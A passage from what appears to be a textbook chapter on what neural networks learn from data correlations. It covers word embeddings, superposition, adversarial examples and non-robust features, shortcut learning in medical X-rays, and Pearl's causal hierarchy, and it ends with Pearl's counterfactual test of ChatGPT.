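If neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, their average is the best single number to keep, and z becomes a latent feature for overall brightness. But this code discards the difference between the pixels, which is all the edge detector used. An autoencoder keeps the information that explains most of the variation in its input, and a later task may depend on what it discards.

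A network can also learn without labels by predicting a hidden part of its input, such as a patch of a photograph or a word in a sentence. A feature that separates birds from fish helps it fill the gap in "the canary spread its ___", even though nobody labelled anything as a bird or a fish. Language models learn this way, by predicting each word from the words before it.

### Directions of meaning from word counts

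Text is the clearest example of how much such training can extract from correlations alone. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. *word2vec* is a small network that learns such vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. It became known for an odd kind of arithmetic, in which the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) notes that very different methods for computing word vectors shared this property and calls the reason a mystery.

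Part of the answer is that these methods use the same statistics. For two words i and j, let

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

This ratio compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In an invented example, "king" occurs near "throne" eight times as often as chance would predict:

| | throne | he | gown |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| woman | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
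| king | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| queen | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the rows into the vectors (0, 1, −1) for "man", (0, −1, 1) for "woman", (3, 1, 0) for "king" and (3, −1, 2) for "queen". King minus man plus woman is then (3, −1, 2), the vector for "queen". The arithmetic works because being royal multiplies each ratio by the same factor for men and women, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The same arithmetic on the raw ratios gives (8, 0.5, 2.5), which differs from the "queen" row in the last column.

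A real table has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, so the vectors have to compress it. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that *word2vec* in effect factorises a table of such logarithms. This factorisation is much like the singular value decomposition of the animal and plant table, whose strongest modes carried the broadest distinctions.

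*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) lists four observations that a theory should explain. The analogies already appear in the strongest modes of M. They improve as more modes are added, then level off. They work better with logarithms. They also remain when every word pair that makes up the analogy, such as king–queen and man–woman, is removed from the text. The paper's mathematical model of co-occurrence reproduces all four. The invented table suggests why the analogies can survive this removal, since it contains no count of "king" near "queen" and the analogy comes entirely from the other words around them.

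These directions can appear at different times. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* applies the equations of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model of next-word prediction, in which concepts correspond to the main modes of the text statistics. The network learns these modes at different times with the ordinary squared loss, but simultaneously with a suitably weighted squared loss, so the order depends on the loss as well as the language. Language models normally use a different loss, cross-entropy, for which no such exact solution is available.

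### More features than dimensions

Many words have several meanings but only one vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) explains how that vector combines the meanings, using a model in which the topic of a text is a slowly drifting vector c, and a word with vector v appears with probability proportional to e^(c·v). In this model, the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have. The vector for "tie", for example, would combine a vector for the garment with one for the drawn match.

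A layer can use the same trick to hold more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Take a layer with two units and three features, and give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0)
v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's representation is the sum of the directions of all features present. The next layer reads off a feature by multiplying the representation by that feature's direction entry by entry, adding up the products and applying a ReLU.

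| Features present | Representation | Read-outs before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it comes through perfectly because the ReLU removes its overlap with the other two. When two are active, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

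The overlapping arrangement therefore helps when features are rare. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, and the arrangement fails only on those. A layer with each of its two units dedicated to one feature would miss the third feature in 5% of inputs. But if each feature is present half the time, the overlapping arrangement fails on half of all inputs.

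In such a layer, no unit stands for a single feature. The first unit is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is present. This makes individual units hard to interpret, which is why researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features.

### Latent features and latent variables

Even a layer with plenty of room may not contain the variables that produced the data. Suppose the pictures of the sliding door depend on two independent latent variables, the door's position p and the daylight q, and that each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

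u = (p + q)/√2
v = (p − q)/√2

Like p and q, the mixtures u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. Any rule that produces a picture from p and q can be rewritten as a rule that produces the same picture from u and v. A network trained only on pictures, however many, therefore cannot identify the real pair.

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any set of two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many other sets mix all the originals but produce exactly the same distribution of data. Unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate variables from unlabelled data, therefore cannot succeed without further assumptions or information. A few labels, or knowledge of which variable changed between two pictures, can be enough to rule out the mixtures.

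Autoencoders have a similar freedom in their codes, since doubling every number in the code and halving the decoder's weights leaves the output unchanged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this for linear autoencoders in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In these models, the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the code. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how far the code is stretched in each direction, and more data does not change that. With weight decay, repeated runs on the same data produce the same distances between codes. The codes from one run can still be rotated relative to those from another, so the third number in one run's codes may not correspond to any single number in the other's.

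A code can nevertheless hold useful information about a latent variable such as a disease. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on maps of grey matter from the brain MRI scans of 818 people, some healthy, some with mild cognitive impairment and some with Alzheimer's disease. A full-size map has about 2.1 million voxels, small cubes that hold one value each. Each of the encoder's three layers applies the same small filters across the whole brain and halves the resolution in every direction, while the number of features at each point grows from 1 to 16, then 32, then 64. The resulting code has about 311,000 numbers.

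The researchers reduced the codes to their main directions of variation and tested whether these, together with the amount of grey matter in each of 116 brain regions, could separate the diagnoses. Combined with grey matter, the first two directions could separate healthy people from Alzheimer's patients in every region, but could not separate healthy people from those with stable mild impairment in any region.

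So the codes contained information related to Alzheimer's disease, although the training loss included no diagnosis. Success in every region suggests that the two directions track widespread tissue loss rather than 116 separate signs. The test measured errors on the same people, with a statistical correction, instead of on new patients. Gorriz and colleagues warn against reading too much into such codes. With 300 people, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant but explains only about 1.2% of the variation.

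### Do different networks converge?

Two networks that encode inputs differently may still place the same pairs of inputs close together. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens more as networks become more capable. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

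Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to an image network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that the two lists share. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of networks, compared with about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models scored higher, and this trend was the basis for the claim of convergence.

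Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Wide layers look more alike by chance, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times, recorded the best score each time and used those scores to set a threshold, counting only similarity above it. After this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall layout.

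Koepke and colleagues also challenged the evidence from neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on the closest match to a photograph of a car because there are few other cars. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between image networks and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score held steady only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models also no longer followed the upward trend.

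They conclude that images and text share broad categories and differ in the details. Their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, support this less clearly, because the gap between image and language networks was similar at both levels. For the ordering of images within a category, agreement between image and language networks reached 77–85% of the level found between image networks. For the layout of whole categories, agreement was 0.79 between image and language networks and at least 0.94 between image networks.

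Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they apply different tests to the same networks. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, so any two networks that differ in detail should score lower on it. They also question the correction that made the trend in CKA fade, which subtracts the highest chance level found at any pair of layers. That level can grow faster with network size than the real similarity does. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but the trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the overall layout, but the low agreement between images and text on fine detail is not in dispute.

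Networks may agree without having found the latent variables behind their data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. If most photographs of cows show grass and most captions about cows mention it, an image network and a language model can both learn to represent cows and meadows as similar. Their agreement then reflects how people photograph and describe cows.

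## Which correlations a network comes to use

A photograph of a cow in a meadow contains many features that predict the label "cow", including the animal's outline, the green background and pixel patterns too faint for anyone to notice. A network can lower its loss by using any of them, and the ones it comes to rely on determine how it behaves when the background changes or somebody tampers with the pixels.

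### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change that people could not see. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the altered pixels often carry features that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had suspected that such errors came from random noise the network had memorised.

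Their definitions use standardised features and a label y of −1 or +1. A feature f is useful if, for some positive ρ,

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ

When the two labels are equally common, this average is the strict correlation between feature and label. The feature is robustly useful if, for some positive γ,

E[minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a small change to the input, drawn from an allowed set. Taking the minimum means using, for each image, the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, because tiny changes can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

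A feature can be both accurate and fragile, as in an invented collection of photographs labelled +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In these photographs, 10,000 of the pixels are slightly brighter in cats, with a mean of 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the animals apart, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right animal 97.7% of the time. A second feature, the contrast along the outline of an ear, is either +1 or −1 and gives the right animal 90% of the time.

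| | Average of 10,000 pixels | Contrast along the ear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own | 97.7% | 90% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Correlation after the worst change of 0.04 per pixel | −0.89 | 0.72 |

A change of 0.04 is small compared with each pixel's random spread, but it completely reverses the first feature because it shifts all 10,000 pixels in the same direction.

Ordinary training does not distinguish the two kinds of feature because its loss contains only the first average. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

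−E[y × (b + Σ w_f × f(x))]

where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant. As in the linear neuron described earlier, each weight grows in proportion to its feature's correlation with the label. In the example, the pixel average gets a slightly stronger push than the ear.

Adversarial training changes this by computing the loss on the worst allowed version of every image. The pixel average then has a correlation of −0.89, so any weight on it raises the loss, and training removes that weight. The network also becomes somewhat less accurate on normal images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured these effects in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 94.1% of normal test images correctly, compared with 87.8% for an adversarially trained one. When an attacker could change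 each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, accuracy fell to 0.7% for the ordinary network and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone could teach a network to recognise normal photographs. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on normal images.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different target class, such as "cat".
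3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the network classifies the image as a cat, while keeping the total change very small.
4. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Train a new network on a whole collection of such images, then test it on normal images with their true labels.

The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. With random targets, a dog's visible shape no longer predicted any label. With fixed targets, every dog received the same wrong label, so its visible shape predicted the label during training but would lead to the wrong answer on the test. The table gives the accuracy on normal test images for CIFAR-10 and a selection of ImageNet classes.

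| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained something that also distinguishes real dogs from real cats.

The version with fixed targets is the stricter test, although its scores are lower. In the random version, the alterations might have added faint visible cat features to the images labeled "cat". Gabriel Goh, who replied to the study in the journal *Distill*, measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the result with fixed targets, because the much stronger visible features all point to the wrong class. The scores also show that a network picks up non-robust features even when robust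 ones predict the training labels.

A second experiment changed which features a data set contained. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network were close to those of a chosen training image. They gave the new image the chosen image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a fairly robust network if the images had been made using an adversarially trained network. If they had been made using an ordinary network, the resulting network was accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness.

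The theory may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same non-robust features from similar data, reversing those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from these images.

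### Errors that belong to a single network

Some adversarial examples contain nothing that another network could learn. Preetum Nakkiran, also replying in *Distill*, constructed examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a useful classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

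Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. They concluded that the attack had changed a feature of the data if the altered image also changed the copies' outputs, and called it an adversarial bug if the image fooled only the original. They scored the change in the copies' outputs from 0, for no change, to about 1, for a change as large as the difference between normal images of the two classes.

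| Largest change per pixel | Images still classified correctly | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited bugs, whereas the strongest almost always changed features that the copies shared. The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images that they had designed to fool only one network, and about 86% returned to the correct label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

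Different training methods reduce the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights that keep the loss low even when they vary slightly. It greatly reduced the number of bugs but did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to alter the shared features. Adversarial training made the necessary change about four times as large.

This method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. A real feature of the data that only one copy learned would count as a bug, so the division between features and bugs is approximate. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two.

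### Usefulness under other kinds of training

A different objection accepts that non-robust features help a classifier but denies that they say much about the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that need none:

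- Contrastive learning gives similar representations to altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models restore images after somebody has added noise.

They used the procedure from Ilyas and colleagues' second experiment to build images with only robust or only non-robust features, and trained a network on them with each method. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained after training on normal images. Their final score is the lowest of the four ratios.

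| Lowest ratio across four methods | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With labels alone, the CIFAR-10 ratios from the original study are almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different types of network trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the type of network was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

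The scores alone do not establish that conclusion. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to make it preserve a faint pattern that accounts for almost none of the variation in the pixels, even if the pattern separates cats from dogs perfectly. The two-pixel autoencoder described earlier discarded the difference between its pixels for the same reason. However, Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and those did not carry over to other methods either. Features that people can see do carry over, so the two kinds do differ in this respect.

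Li and colleagues also questioned the theory's claim about robust features. Under a stronger attack, networks trained on the "robust" images were much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make those images. Crawford and colleagues found the same gap. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, accuracy was 2.0% for training on the "robust" images and 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the images and that ordinary training picks up again.

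### Superposition as a source of adversarial examples

None of this explains how a small change travels through a network's layers. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two units stores four features in these directions:

cat = (1, 0)
truck = (−1, 0)
dog = (0, 1)
ship = (0, −1)

An image with 0.6 of "cat" and 0.5 of "dog" has the representation (0.6, 0.5), and the network classifies it as "cat". If an attacker adds 0.15 of "truck", the representation becomes (0.45, 0.5) and the classification changes to "dog", although the image still contains more "cat" than anything else. If each feature had its own unit, adding "truck" would have left the cat signal at 0.6.

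Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks of this kind. They calculated the most effective attack from the feature directions and compared it with the attacks a standard search found. The calculated attack was nearly parallel to the found ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the layer as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

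Correlations in the data also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. With independent inputs, each training run arranged the features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes had a fixed circular order and inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because they learned from the same correlations, even if the weakness lies in how they store features.

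The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer, so superposition can matter even in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

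Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a representation as a few active features, reproduced the representations of robust networks more accurately than those of less robust ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

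They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. An attack that makes a dog look like a cat to the network must activate a mixture of features that interfere with one another, and many of these are useful for recognising real cats. A new network trained on the altered images could learn those useful features. On this view, a feature may be fragile because of how the network stores it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data.

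The two accounts can both be true. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a small network on 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, so it had fewer to store and superposition fell. The result depends heavily on the set-up, because the faint features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones and an attack could easily swamp them. Whether the same happens with natural images is still an open question.

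### Artefacts or knowledge

If non-robust features predict labels on new images, scientists have to decide whether to treat them as discoveries. Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet nobody would predict that emeralds will be blue after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours categories like green because such categories helped their ancestors survive. A network has no such ancestry, so it may generalise successfully from features that people would never consider.

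Buckner warns that some predictive features are artefacts, by-products of processing rather than features of the world, though they can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph predicts where the light source is, but it comes from the camera, not the scene. A feature is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans.

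Buckner proposes classifying such features by what causes them and then testing them in two ways. The first is triangulation, in which researchers apply very different methods to the same data and check whether the same feature appears. The results so far are mixed, since many non-robust features recur across types of network but not across methods of training. The second is intervention. If changing a feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, then the feature is probably more than an artefact. A feature can predict well and still fail this test. Buckner used to get a migraine with visual disturbances when he cycled through one sunlit forest. The disturbances predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

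Some evidence links non-robust features to recognisable objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many respond to small parts of patterns that people can see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on altered images with random targets, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on images built to contain only robust ones. The networks did better than guessing, which they should not have done if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

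| Accuracy on images with only robust features | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |
| Trained with random targets | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Trained with fixed targets | 11–14% | 22–24% |

The networks did better than chance in every case, but only barely on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets, where any visible feature the network had learned would lower its accuracy. Because of that test, the figures are a lower limit on the overlap. There may also be other non-robust features that have no connection with anything people see.

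### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. It can be easy to see and impossible to hide with tiny changes to the pixels, like the letter radiographers place in the corner of many X-rays to mark the patient's left or right side. If one hospital uses a distinctive letter and also treats more pneumonia, a network can use the letter to predict the disease.

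Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported a problem of this kind in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018). They combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gives an AUC of about 0.86, without using any information about the lungs. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The network they trained to detect pneumonia reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

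Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut. Many research groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained detectors on such data in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* and found that the detectors did much worse on images from other hospitals. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that the output is most sensitive to, highlighted the lungs but also the edges of the images and the letters that mark left and right.

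Some predictions are implausible enough to reveal that a network is using a shortcut. *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee X-ray is very unlikely to show either habit directly, but it can reveal the clinic, the machine and the patient's sex, all of which may correlate with diet. If the label had been a plausible disease, the same AUC could have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

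These failures would be easy to miss with the usual test on held-back images if those images came from the same hospitals as the training images, because the shortcut would predict their labels too. Testing at a new hospital is more informative, although accuracy can also drop there because the mix of patients or the standards of diagnosis differ.

### Race from X-rays

*AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported a correlation that was much harder to explain. Networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no sign in a chest X-ray that would allow this.

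The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' recorded diseases did little better, at 0.61. They then removed either fine detail or broad differences in brightness from the images. The networks still recognised race in images so degraded that people could hardly tell they were X-rays. This suggests that the information is not confined to one part of the body or one level of detail. The source may not be anatomical, because differences in how hospitals take or process images could also affect the whole picture.

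Later work traced part of the effect to such differences. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays and Mitigating These Factors Reduces Underdiagnosis Bias*, changed the contrast range and field of view of existing X-rays and found that the networks' predictions of race shifted. The patient was the same in each case, so the image settings must have caused the shift. In the training data, these settings and the direction of the X-ray beam differed between racial groups. Accounting for beam direction also reduced a gap between groups in how often a diagnostic network missed disease.

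This applies Buckner's recommended intervention to the image. It shows that the settings influence the predictions, but does not explain the rest of the signal. The result also matters for diagnosis, because a network that can recover race may come to use race, or the settings that accompany it, whenever they correlate with the disease label.

### What decides between competing correlations

Which correlations a network uses depends heavily on how strong each one is in the training data. Suppose a sign in the lungs matches the diagnosis in 80% of X-rays, and a hospital marker matches it in some other percentage. Each is −1 or +1 equally often, and the two are related only through the diagnosis. The table shows the weights that give a linear network the lowest squared error.

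| Marker matches diagnosis | Weight on marker | Weight on lung sign | Accuracy at same hospitals | Accuracy where marker is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.28 | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The lung sign is equally informative in every row. The network gives it less weight when the marker is good, because training responds only to the remaining error and a good marker leaves less of it. Once the marker matches the label more often than the lung sign does, the network follows the marker whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy rises at the original hospitals but drops to chance elsewhere.

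Zech and colleagues made a similar comparison with real X-rays. They selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common at two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With the tenfold difference, the network did better on new images from the same hospitals, but no better on images from Indiana.

Frequency matters because a feature can affect the average only in the images where it appears. Suppose a feature appears in 4% of images and is always right when present, with a value of +1 or −1 to match the label and 0 when absent. Its correlation with the label is √0.04, or 0.2. A feature that is present in every image but right only 65% of the time has a correlation of 0.3. The deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues learn stronger correlations sooner, so they would learn the common but unreliable feature sooner than the rare, reliable one. A rare exception to a shortcut,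 such as a cow on a beach, has little influence for the same reason.

A feature's simplicity can outweigh both. Suppose a diagnosis depends on a combination of four measurements, but a single marker also correlates with it. Under a rule conjectured by Abbe and colleagues, a network may need far longer to find the combination than the marker. By the time it finds the combination, using the marker may already have removed most of the error. Crawford and colleagues likewise attribute adversarial examples partly to a tendency to use the simplest features that solve the task.

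However, "simple" has to mean easy for the network. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' pictures of planes and trucks, the network was late in learning to use the coloured star, which most people would consider the easiest clue. One likely reason is that the star covered few pixels and so contributed little to the network's early updates. The network learned the other features sooner, and once they fitted the training pictures, little error was left to change the weights on the star.

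## Whether correlation is all a network learns

Better data could in principle rid a network of its shortcut features. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, raises the more basic objection that even a network that perfectly captured every correlation in its data could not answer questions about causes. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018).

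### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association (seeing)**, written P(y | x): how does observing x change the probability of y? For example, what does a symptom reveal about a disease?
- **Intervention (doing)**, written P(y | do(x)): what happens to y if somebody sets x to a chosen value? For example, will aspirin cure my headache?
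- **Counterfactuals (imagining)**, written P(y_x | x′, y′): what would y have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened? For example, was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop's records can show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because conditions may have been different when prices rose in the past. Pearl argues that changing the loss function would not help, since a system that optimises any property of the observed data stays at the level of association. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised and unsupervised learning at that level. It matches intervention with multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying options and observing the rewards.

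A hypothetical set of 100 brain scans illustrates why the levels differ. Some scans show a deposit, and some of the patients have a disease.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 40 | 10 |
| No deposit | 10 | 40 |

The strict correlation between deposit and disease is 0.6. Perhaps the disease affects half of all people and causes a deposit in 80% of them, while 20% of healthy people also have a deposit. Or perhaps half of all people get a deposit, which raises their risk of the disease from 20% to 80%. Both explanations produce the same data, but a drug that prevents the deposit would reduce the disease only if the second is true.

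| | Disease causes deposit | Deposit causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rate where the scan shows a deposit | 80% | 80% |
| Disease rate where it shows none | 20% | 20% |
| Disease rate if everybody takes the drug | 50% | 20% |

A network trained on these scans would correctly give a patient with a deposit an 80% chance of disease. That is a good reason to order more tests under either account. But the drug would spare 30 people in 100 under one account and nobody under the other, so the prediction alone can't justify prescribing it, even if the network is trained on a million more scans of the same kind.

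Even a drug trial leaves counterfactual questions open. Suppose half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. If a patient took it and recovered, the trial can't show whether they would have recovered anyway.

### Signal, content and conclusions

The criticism that networks "only learn correlations" can be about the training signal, what the network has learned, or the conclusions it can support. Pearl's argument is about the conclusions. Training is correlational, at least in the loose sense, although gradient descent can go beyond correlational queries. This does not settle whether what the network has learned, or the conclusions it can support, are also limited to correlations.

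Suppose researchers train a network to predict recovery (y) from a patient's scan (x) and treatment (t), and a coin toss decided who got the treatment. The coin has no connection with anything else about the patient, so

P(y | do(t), x) = P(y | t, x)

When treatment is assigned at random, the difference between the network's outputs with and without treatment estimates the effect of the treatment on patients with similar scans. If doctors had chosen who was treated, gradient descent would have used the same kind of average products, but the network might have learned only that doctors treat the sickest patients. Whether the difference has a causal meaning depends on how the data were produced, which the researchers have to know from another source.

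Unlabelled training data can also contain traces of an intervention. Suppose a vaccine halves the rate of the disease at a second hospital. If the disease causes the deposit, the share of scans with a deposit should fall from 50% to 35%. If the deposit causes the disease, the share should stay at 50%. Someone who knew about the vaccine could then infer the causal direction from the second hospital's unlabelled scans.

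### Causal knowledge in text

Language models learn from text, which is full of reports of experiments, accidents and explanations. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl conceded that the restrictions between levels no longer hold for such systems because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

Pearl tested ChatGPT on a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT digressed at first, but after some prompting it answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. Pearl gave this answer an A+ but denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected it to need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

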